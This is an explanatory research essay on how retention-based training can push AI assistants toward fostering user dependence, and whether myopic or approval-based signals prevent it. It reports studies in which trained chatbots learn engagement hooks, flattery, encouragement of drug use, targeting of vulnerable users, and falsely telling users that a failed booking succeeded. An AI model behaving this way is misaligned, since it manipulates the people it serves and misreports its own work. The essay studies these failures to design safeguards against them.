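# Myopic and approval-based training signals as a guard against retention-driven user dependence

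## Ratings, return visits and dependence

A student gets stuck on 5/6 − 1/3 and asks an AI study assistant for help. The assistant can teach the student to find a common denominator, rewrite both fractions and subtract, or it can reply "1/2" and offer to do the next problem too. The student may well prefer the quick answer tonight, but will then have to open the app again for tomorrow's worksheet, which they could have started alone if they had learned the method.

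Suppose a company trains its assistant partly on whether students come back. If a reply leaves a student stuck and the student returns the next day, training rewards that reply and makes similar ones more common, even if nobody at the company wants this.

Myopic and approval-based training signals are a proposed guard against that outcome. Under a myopic signal, training credits each response only with its own reward, not with anything that happens later. Under an approval-based signal, the reward comes from an overseer, meaning a person, group or model that judges responses during training. Training then relies on the overseer's forecast of what will help the student instead of on what the student does next. One scheme that combines the two is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Whether any such scheme prevents dependence depends on how feedback enters training.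 Explaining this requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own behavior.

### Reward, return and the credit horizon

A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing a response in a given situation. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. A reward is a number that scores one step, which can be a single turn, a whole conversation or a longer period. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

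More reward over what period? The usual answer is the return, the sum of the rewards from the current step onward. (The word is unlucky here, since users also return. A "return visit" is the user's kind.) Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the response at step $t$, and $G_t$ is the discounted return that training is meant to increase. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later has about 35 percent of the weight of an immediate one. With γ = 0.95 it has about 60 percent, and the response's own reward makes up only a twentieth of the total weight in the sum. With γ = 0, $G_t = r_t$, so each response is credited only with its own reward, which is what "myopic" means in this literature.

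Setting the discount factor, γ, to zero does not guarantee that a system will stop encouraging return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Chinese video platform Kuaishou trained its recommender to bring people back. The reward was the time between a user leaving the app and opening it again, which training tried to shorten. Training applied a discount factor of γ between sessions and no discount within a session. In a simulator built on the platform's logs, users returned after an average of 2.001 days with γ = 0 and 1.961 days with γ = 0.9. The live system used γ = 0.95.

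Even the γ = 0 version was learning to produce return visits, because its reward measured whether the user returned. The relevant property for dependence is therefore the credit horizon, which is how far in the future a consequence can occur and still affect the reward for a response. The discount factor partly determines this horizon.

### Ratings and retention metrics

A single-turn rating is a score for one response, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. A user or paid rater gives it on purpose, usually within seconds or minutes. It can reflect whatever that person notices or guesses at the time, including tone, apparent correctness and how pleasant the reply was to read. It can reflect later outcomes, such as what a student manages to do days later, only through the rater's guess about them.

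A retention metric, such as next-day return or daily active users, measures whether users come back. Developers calculate it from usage logs rather than from anything users fill in. It becomes available hours or days after an interaction and reflects everything that influenced the user in the meantime. Cai and colleagues report that social events outside the app disturbed their training signal, that weekdays differed from weekends, and that heavy users came back often whatever the system showed them. They also found it hard to divide the credit for a return visit among the many videos that preceded it. A chatbot developer would face the same problem with the many turns of a week's conversations.

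There is a decent case for using retention anyway. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) treats clicks and similar signals as responses to one interaction, and retention as the product of many, which makes it closer to sustained experience and trust. A person can like an answer that turns out to be useless. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI describes working on measures of long-term usefulness that go beyond whether the user liked an answer in the moment. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it says this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to."

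That inference is sound when usefulness is the main thing bringing people back. The study assistant is a case where it isn't.

### Dependence and useful reliance

Dependence here means use that continues or grows because the user has become less able or willing to do without the system, not because the system serves them better. Much reliance is not dependence in this sense. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet to do sums loses little of value. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, accepts the forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. But if they have said they want to get better at programming, they might not endorse relying on the system for finished code every time.

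"Dependence" is not a diagnosis here. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of twelve studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, which did not establish a distinct behavioral addiction. Milder dependence is also hard to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing scales of AI dependence did not match participants' own reports of feeling dependent. How often people turned to a chatbot, and how their behavior changed over time, looked more informative than session length.

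A return visit alone doesn't show whether a user benefits from the assistant or depends on it. Two students might both open the assistant on Tuesday, one because she understood Monday's lesson and wants to start the next chapter, and the other because he can't begin Monday's homework without help. The log would record both visits the same way. A third student, who learned so well on Monday that he had nothing left to ask, wouldn't return and would count as a loss.

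Continued use is weak evidence that a product makes people dependent or does them good. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games daily, then followed up four weeks after the study ended. By then, 62 percent of the word-game players had kept playing, while 22 percent of the chatbot users had kept using the chatbot. This difference is not enough to conclude that word games create more dependence than the chatbot or do people more good.

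Testing the students without the assistant would distinguish them, and several experiments have used this kind of test. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through twelve fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions already loaded. The sidebar then disappeared without warning before three more problems. The group that had lost its assistant solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. Some of the gap may be an artifact, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant could have helped weak solvers avoid exclusion.

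A larger trial screened people with an unaided pretest instead, and the gap in solving was smaller. People who had used the assistant solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the control group, and there was no statistically significant difference in skipping. The loss was concentrated among the 61 percent of assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison can't establish that hints are harmless.

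In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) varied the assistant's design directly, which is closer to the choice in the opening example. They studied nearly a thousand high school students practicing mathematics. A plain chatbot raised practice grades by 48 percent, but after it was taken away, those students scored 17 percent below students who had never had one. A version with prompts designed to protect learning raised practice grades by 127 percent and largely avoided the later loss.

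AI help does not always erode skill. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and then tested them unaided. Access to AI raised scores, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

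So the way the assistant helps can change what a student can do alone. Liu and colleagues could not observe whether losing that ability leads to more visits, because their sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final test came right after students lost access to the assistant.

Some attempts to bring users back are visible in the text of a response, so an overseer can spot them without knowing what users do later. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behavior in AI assistants, uses a model to look for "engagement hooks," tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Examples include holding back information that the assistant could give at once and making guilt-laden remarks about the user's absence. A bare answer such as "1/2" is harder to judge from the text, because it can be all a carpenter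 needs but doesn't teach a student how to solve the problem.

### Selection without intent

Training can lead a system to encourage dependence even if the system doesn't want to keep its users or scheme to do so. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's training procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

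Suppose a policy has a single adjustable number, the probability of ending a reply with a hook, which starts at 5 percent. If replies with hooks earn more credit on average, each round of updates raises that probability, even though a single number can't contain a plan, a picture of the user or a wish for company. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers and far more ways to vary its replies, and it may also come to represent the goal of keeping users. That would be a further worry, since such a model might find hooks that nobody had rewarded before, but the drift toward dependence doesn't require that goal.

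Kuaishou's recommender is a real system similar to the imaginary one. Its policy outputs eight weights between 0 and 4, which set how much predicted watch time, likes, follows and similar feedback count in ranking videos. After about a hundred days of live use, Cai and colleagues found that people opened the app 0.45 percent more often than under the method it replaced. The effect is small per person, though meaningful for a platform of Kuaishou's size. It may also be benign, if people came back because the videos were better, but the training signal did not distinguish between reasons for returning.

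### Where a long horizon can enter

If training makes dependence more common by giving credit for it, the obvious remedy is to withhold that credit. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a shorter training horizon can remove some, but not all, of a system's incentives to change its users. They also warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic, partly because later consequences can influence training at four points.

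One way future behavior can enter training is through the reward label, the number that scores a response. Kuaishou's label was the time until the user's next visit, so it depended on future behavior even before any discounting. The dependence can also be less obvious. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which describes work at Pinterest, cites earlier recommenders that predict the probability of a return visit or use revisits to saved content as a training target. A predicted return is available immediately, just like a thumbs-up, but a response can still score well on it by enticing the user to come back.

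The optimizer, the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the policy, can also encourage dependence through the way it assigns credit. If it uses a discount factor above zero across sessions, a reply that leaves a student needing help tomorrow also gets credit for the thumbs-up that tomorrow's help will earn, even if the labels themselves don't favor dependence. A toy model of a user who is either independent or dependent is enough to calculate the strength of this incentive.

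An overseer who approves replies based on whether they will serve the student later might draw on knowledge of how people learn. But the overseer might instead consult data on which replies preceded return visits, or be a model trained on such data. In that case, retention shapes the reward even though nobody observes what this particular student does next.

The horizon can also lengthen after training, when a company chooses which version to ship. OpenAI compares candidate models in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, and looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Positive results from users were part of why the company launched the overly flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

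A guard against dependence has to work in all four places, because long-run effects can be rewarded through any one left unguarded. A company could set the discount to zero, reward only single responses, keep every retention figure away from its overseers, and still select for retention by releasing whichever of ten versions brought the most students back the following month.

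## How credit across sessions selects for dependence

Suppose some of the study assistant's students can start a worksheet alone (independent students) and the others can't (dependent students). This example uses invented numbers to show how changing only the credit horizon can change which reply training favors.

### The two-state user

An independent student returns for another session with probability 0.5. A dependent student returns with probability 0.9 and stays dependent. A student who fails to return has left for good.

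In a session with an independent student, the assistant either teaches the method or uses a hook, giving the bare answer and offering to do the next problem too. Teaching gets a rating of 0.8, and the student stays independent. The hook gets 0.7 and makes the student dependent with probability 0.2. Every session with a dependent student gets 0.7. These ratings are the only reward, so the assistant gets no separate reward when a student returns.

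If only one session counts, teaching scores higher than the hook, 0.8 to 0.7. But the hook makes another session more likely. The student returns with probability 0.5 after a lesson and 0.58 after a hook. The 0.58 combines a 0.18 chance that the student returns dependent (0.2 × 0.9) and a 0.40 chance that the student returns still independent (0.8 × 0.5).

Over two sessions, starting with a hook still earns less than teaching both times. Teaching twice earns 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.20 on average. A hook followed by teaching, where teaching is still possible, earns 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.8, or about 1.15.

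Over three sessions, starting with a hook becomes worth more than starting with a lesson. A dependent student who comes back with two sessions left earns the assistant 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.33, while an independent one earns it 1.20. Starting with a hook is therefore worth 0.7 + 0.18 × 1.33 + 0.40 × 1.20 = 1.42, and starting with a lesson is worth 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.20 = 1.40.

The same calculation works for any number of sessions. Let $I_n$ be the most that $n$ sessions can earn on average when the student starts out independent, and $D_n$ the amount they earn when the student is already dependent, with $I_0 = D_0 = 0$. Then

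$$D_n = 0.7 + 0.9\,D_{n-1}$$

$$I_n = \max\{\,0.8 + 0.5\,I_{n-1},\;\; 0.7 + 0.18\,D_{n-1} + 0.40\,I_{n-1}\,\}$$

In the second line, the left-hand option is to teach the user now, and the right-hand option is to give them a reason to return. Both assume that the assistant then does whatever earns the most reward.

| Sessions that count | Teach first | Hook first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
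| 2 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.61 |

With three sessions, the best policy is to leave one hook and then teach any student who is still independent. Leaving hooks in all three sessions would earn only 1.38, because a hook near the end comes too late to increase the total. With more sessions, the best policy is to leave hooks until two sessions remain.

With no limit on the number of sessions, a dependent student is worth 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7. Always leaving a hook is then worth 3.27, and always teaching is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.6. Leaving hooks is worth about twice as much because students come back more often, even though they rate each session lower. The assistant that always leaves hooks gets an average of about 4.7 sessions per student at 0.7 each, while the one that always teaches gets two at 0.8 each.

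If a discount factor between sessions replaces the fixed number of sessions, hooks are worth more than teaching once the factor passes about 0.61. At 0.95, Kuaishou's value, hooks are worth 2.46 and teaching 1.52.

Of the invented numbers, the return rate of dependent students matters much more than the share of students the hook makes dependent. With no limit on sessions, a hook that made only one student in fifty dependent would still narrowly beat teaching. But if dependent students returned with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, teaching would win at every horizon. So a hook that rarely works can still beat teaching, provided the few people it works on come back far more often.

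The example also assumes that students rate a lesson above a bare answer. If they rated the bare answer higher, training on single sessions would favor it too, so a shorter horizon would not help. If the company rewarded the return visit itself, the hook would score higher even within a single step, 0.58 to 0.50.

### When the scorer changes

Carroll and colleagues give a general account of systems that can change the people who score them. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of situations, actions, the chance that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each step. They add the user's "cognitive state," written θ, which covers anything that affects how the user evaluates the system, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action can then earn different rewards from the same person at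 different times.

A recommender that learns from clicks collects each click from the user as he or she is at that moment. Training on the total therefore maximizes what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = r_0(\theta_0) + r_1(\theta_1) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta_{H-1})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon in steps, $\theta_t$ is the user's state at step $t$, and $r_t(\theta_t)$ is the score that the user, in that state, gives to what happens at that step. Summing the study assistant's ratings across sessions does the same thing, with θ being either "independent" or "dependent." (Scoring everything by the user's initial preferences is an alternative with problems of its own.)

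In their main example, the system can at each step either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores the exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at +100. If the system then does nothing, he goes back to his old self. Over two steps, the −100 and the +100 cancel out. Over any longer horizon, the policy with the highest real-time reward exposes him at every step, although the original Bob never wanted this.

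One could object that if the converted Bob really values the material that much, perhaps the system should convert him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes scores from different versions of a person can be compared and added up. Letting the original Bob score the first exposure much lower, say at −1,000, wouldn't help either. The converted Bob could raise his scores in response, and each could keep answering the other with more extreme scores.

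In another of their examples, both versions of the user would rather be left alone, so judging the outcome doesn't require taking sides between them. In the ordinary state, the user scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the altered state, the user scores both higher, at 25 and 20. Over two steps, leaving the user alone gives a total reward of 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the user once and then stopping gives 0 + 25 = 25. Over longer horizons, the policy that maximizes real-time reward influences the user at every step except the last. Dependence could raise reward in this way if people who need an assistant also rate it more generously. The two-state student example shows that dependence can raise reward even without higher ratings, as long as people come back more often.

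The mathematics can't determine whether an influence is bad, so calling the hook harmful requires a judgment about dependence that isn't in the reward. Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's story with an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired user into an energized state, and they find that result hard to judge. A good teacher changes students too, and some students return because they have become more interested in the subject.

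### What the horizon does in general

Carroll and colleagues also prove that long horizons favor influence in a class of cases. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence the user if every optimal policy makes the user's way of scoring develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. This includes side effects, so the system doesn't have to aim at the change.

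The theorem applies when the following conditions hold:

- The model is finite, and each action has a certain outcome.
- The user has two possible ways of scoring and starts with the uninfluenced one.
- Only a particular action, in a situation the system can reach, switches the user to the other way of scoring, and the switch is permanent.
- After the switch, some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step than any policy that never makes the switch.

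Under these conditions, real-time reward creates an incentive to influence the user once the horizon is long enough. In the proof, a policy that influences the user may lose reward while reaching the right situation and changing the user, but only over a limited number of steps. After that, it earns more per step on average than one that doesn't, so over enough steps the gain exceeds the earlier loss.

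Carroll and colleagues describe the conditions as weak, which is fair for the last one but less so for certainty and permanence, because people respond unpredictably and a dependent student might recover. The two-state student also falls outside the theorem. The hook works only some of the time, and every student eventually leaves, so the average reward over an endless future is zero for both policies. The hook still yields more reward in that example for a similar reason, since it lowers reward by 0.1 once and raises it over many later visits, but showing this took a separate calculation. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may never find.

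A shorter horizon can prevent influence in two ways. If changing a user takes five sessions of groundwork, a system that trains on two-session episodes can't finish the groundwork during training, so training can't reinforce the plan. If the system can change the user quickly but the benefits arrive late, the reward it gains before the episode ends may not make up for the reward it gives up to make the change. The hook over two sessions is an example of the second.

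But some influence raises engagement immediately and lowers it later. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement today than real news, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations and less engaged from then on. A recommender that plans one step ahead always picks clickbait, while one that plans further ahead serves news because it accounts for the later drop in engagement. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons.

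The paper also gives an example in which influencing the user earns a higher total reward than leaving them alone only at intermediate horizons. Leaving the user alone earns a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the user earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as the appeal wears off. The total reward from influence is lower if fewer than six steps count, higher if between six and fifteen count, and lower again from sixteen on.

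So a company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait could end up rewarding habit-forming recommendations, and shortening the horizon again could bring the clickbait back. Carroll and colleagues present this trade-off as a hypothetical, and say it remains an open question whether current recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. For the study assistant, cutting credit at the end of a session removes the reward for hooks that bring the student back, but not the reward for anything that pleases the student tonight and does damage later.

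### A recommender that learns to change its users

Even if a calculation shows that a strategy earns more reward, a learning system may not find it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether one would, using simulated readers of political news. Their system made 30 recommendations in a row to one reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned 1 point per click. With a discount factor of 0.999, a click on the last recommendation counted about 97 percent as much as a click on the first.

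The system trained on five readers with different tastes. A "strong left" reader, for example, began with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in a polarization effect, so that showing partisan readers an article from the opposing side tended to raise their chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to a cap of 75 percent. The system had no direct access to these probabilities, only a count of what it had shown and what the reader had clicked.

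The system was trained with Q-learning, which estimates the total reward each action will lead to in each situation. With left-wing readers, the trained system mostly used the first quarter of its recommendations to find out what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which made them more partisan. For the rest of the run it showed them left-wing articles and got clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and it showed centrist articles to the centrist reader, whom it couldn't polarize. It used the same strategy with readers it had not encountered in training.

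This resembles the best three-session policy for the study assistant, which gives up some early reward to change the user and benefits later. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose that a system exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where its actions didn't affect the user's later preferences. The study assistant meets an analogous test once three sessions count toward its reward, because it would always teach if hooks couldn't make anyone dependent.

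Tampering earned the simulated recommender little more reward than a simple strategy that recommended at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with whichever source had drawn the most clicks per article. Repeated training runs still arrived at the tampering strategy. This suggests that a small advantage can be enough for training to select tampering, at least with a learning method that provably approaches the best policy given enough training. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the method for that reason, and acknowledge that the neural-network versions used in industry might settle on a harmless policy instead.

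The simulation is evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can find a delayed payoff that comes from changing the user. It isn't evidence that real readers polarize this way, because the designers built that effect into the simulation. It also provides no direct evidence about dependence, because every simulated reader stayed for all 30 recommendations and none could leave or return.

### Systems trained for engagement and retention

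Companies have trained real systems to bring people back or keep them talking. How this changed people's use of the systems is well documented, but little is known about its effect on dependence.

Kuaishou's recommender is the clearest case of credit across sessions. Cai and colleagues report more frequent app openings and increases of 0.2 percent in daily active users, 0.053 percent in next-day retention and 0.063 percent in seven-day retention. They consider a 0.01 percent change in retention statistically significant on this kind of platform. The gains grew slowly for about 80 days, then sharply until about day 100.

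Their simulator results suggest that the longer horizon accounted for the smaller part of the improvement. The higher discount factor cut the average time to return by 0.040 days, and their other techniques, such as corrections for noisy return times and separate policies for heavy and light users, cut it by another 0.069 days.

None of this shows why people came back, and neither does Pinterest's definition of success. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* looks for behavior that precedes a lasting rise in use. It defines such a rise as going from at most one active day a week for two weeks to at least three active days a week for the next two. About 4 percent of light users made that change.

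Published training signals for chatbots have tended to end well before the user's next visit. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers took labels from chat logs. One marked whether the user kept talking after a reply, another marked whether the user kept the reply instead of pressing the button for a new one, and a combined label required both. A small model learned to predict each label. The chatbot then drafted several replies, normally four, and sent the one with the highest predicted score.

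Irvine and colleagues gave each version to a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared it with the same chatbot without a scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention gains are relative to the unscored chatbot's rate and have margins of about 4.5 percentage points. All three labels described events within one conversation, yet each raised the share of users still active a month later. So a short credit horizon removes the direct reward for raising retention but doesn't keep retention from rising.

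The table also suggests that the returning users were not simply dependent on the chatbot. The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, while avoiding replies that users wanted to replace raised it twice as much. People may have come back because the chatbot annoyed them less, but the experiment did not measure well-being or dependence, so it cannot confirm this. In another of Chai's tests, delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3 percent, so usage can change for reasons that have little to do with attachment to the product.

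Meta's more recent system is larger and more elaborate. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen generations of language models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with engagement as the stated goal. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, and used two of these to help select training examples. One predicted a thumbs-up, and the other whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

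Seven of the eight models that Meta released to the public between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth, Meta's two measures of how people used the characters. Nie and colleagues say that how to use user behavior effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open question. Their results show that repeated rounds of training on short-range signals can increase use substantially. A week is too short to tell whether the increase lasted, and the engagement figures don't measure dependence.

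### Heavy use and dependence

The engagement results would be worrying on their own if more use reliably produced dependence. The most direct evidence on whether it does is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

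The researchers measured emotional dependence on a five-point scale that covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The scale captures whether users are less willing to do without the system, but not whether they are less able to.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month with higher emotional dependence, after adjustment for their scores near the start (a regression coefficient of 0.10). They also had more compulsive or excessive use, were lonelier and socialized less. But the trial didn't randomize time. Participants chose how far to go beyond the five minutes, and their daily averages ranged from about 1 minute to nearly 28. Heavy use may have made people dependent, people who were becoming dependent may have used the chatbot more, or a bad month may have caused both. The trial also lacked a group that didn't use a chatbot, so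 it can't separate the average changes over the month from effects of the season or other outside events.

The randomized part of the trial complicates the link between use and dependence. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot the most, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text users. But when the analysis controlled for time spent, they were less emotionally dependent than the text users. This comparison is imperfect because the voice itself affected how long people talked, and the advantages of voice faded at high use. Still, the result is a reason not to treat minutes of use as a measure of dependence.

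Time spent was more strongly associated with emotional dependence among people assigned to non-personal conversations than among those who could talk about anything. A study assistant mostly handles non-personal topics, so the lack of intimate conversation may protect its users less than one would expect.

Neither the trial nor the engagement experiments tested whether changing how a model is trained changes how dependent its users become. Fang and colleagues varied how people used a finished model, but not how OpenAI had trained it. Chai and Meta changed what their systems selected for, but measured only use. A direct test would randomly assign students to two versions of the same assistant, one trained with credit for a single session and one with credit across many sessions, and later have them do a worksheet without the assistant.

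Such a test would need to look beyond the average student. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper to the trial, analyzed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. Emotional exchanges are not the same as dependence, but if dependence is similarly concentrated, the average student could look fine while a few students who return almost every day supply most of the reward for hooks.

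## What ratings of single responses select for

If the company scores each of the study assistant's replies with a single-turn rating and ignores everything that happens afterward, a hook earns no credit for the extra visits it causes. In the two-state example, the lesson then scores higher than the hook, 0.8 to 0.7.

But if people like a reply that also makes them dependent, a single-turn rating rewards it.

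### When the hook is the more pleasant reply

Suppose the hook now includes flattery, such as telling the student that they have a head for math. Independent students rate the flattering hook at 0.85, and everything else in the example stays the same. The hook then beats the lesson by 0.05 even with a horizon of one session, which is the shortest possible.

The hook also wins at longer horizons, by a larger margin. Over two sessions, starting with the hook is worth about 1.32 and starting with a lesson about 1.23. With no limit on sessions, the totals are 3.52 and 2.56. Cutting the horizon to one session shrinks the hook's advantage from 0.96 to 0.05 but doesn't reverse it. Even a small advantage may be enough, as it was for Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated news recommender.

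Most students might see through the flattery. Suppose only 2 in 100 rate the hook at 0.85 and the other 98 rate it at 0.7. An assistant that treats everyone alike then earns higher ratings by teaching, because the hook averages 0.703 and the lesson averages 0.800. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart can raise the average to 0.801 by flattering the 2 and teaching the 98. Anyone watching the average would miss the change, but those 2 students would get the hook instead of a lesson.

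### Training on simulated thumbs-up feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce strategies like these. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained open model from Meta. Other language models played the users and scored the chatbot's replies.

In each round, the chatbot talked to many simulated users, and the researchers kept the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations as thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. They updated the chatbot on these examples and used the new version in the next round, repeating this until the scores stopped rising. The update method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses separate approvals and disapprovals instead of side-by-side comparisons, which suits the feedback that companies get free from users.

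The experiment had four settings, with conversations one or two turns long.

| Setting | Turns | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Is tempted by something harmful, such as drug use, and wants support for it | To encourage it |
| Political questions | 1 | Asks about a contested topic in a way that shows their own view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |
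| Booking assistance | 2 | Wants a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To lie that it succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | 2 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user toward it |

The chatbot learned these behaviors within a few rounds, although the original model had mostly behaved well, apart from being rather agreeable about politics. Larger Google Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

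The one-turn settings give cleaner evidence about single-response ratings. In therapy talk, the chatbot got credit for only one reply, and it still learned to encourage drug use and violence. The two-turn settings added up the scores across the conversation, so an early reply could earn credit for its effect on a later score. Action advice relied on this, because simulated users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and scored the chatbot higher afterward. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic.

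They then changed the therapy-talk setting so that most simulated users rewarded sound advice and only a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior with them while advising everyone else properly. It identified them from background information about each user. The study assistant could find its 2 students in 100 the same way.

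The vulnerable users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or "overdependent on the chatbot therapist," though targeting also emerged when the backgrounds gave no such hint. The experiment shows that a model trained on ratings can learn to exploit people who are already dependent, but no simulated user became dependent or returned for another session.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75 percent of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could falsely reassure a developer. The tests were already weak at detecting the behavior. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

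The other remedy was a veto, in which a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful before they could count as good examples. This often helped, but no version worked everywhere. In booking assistance, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In therapy talk, the veto removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned some of the behavior from borderline ones that got through. A veto on the study assistant might likewise remove guilt trips but miss bare answers.

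The biggest limitation is that all the feedback was simulated, and Williams and colleagues set up the scoring so that it could be gamed. They argue that the results matter as long as a small share of real users would score replies this way. The experiment also can't show how much a short horizon helps. Exploratory runs of up to ten steps produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but training was so unstable at that length that they attribute this result to the method.

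### What people reward in a reply

Like the simulated users, real people tend to reward sycophancy, which means excessive agreement or flattery. It was the fault in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

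Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chat, they also said they were 13 percent more likely to use the model again for similar questions. The replies also left them about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or repair the relationship in other ways. Training on those quality ratings would therefore favor replies that increase users' intention to return, even if the training did not reward return visits.

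Two features of the design limit this conclusion. The other chatbot disapproved of what users had done, so the ratings may partly reflect a dislike of being told off. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. They also measured what people said they would do, and intending to use a model again is much weaker than the dependence mentioned in the paper's title.

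A later set of experiments did include a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

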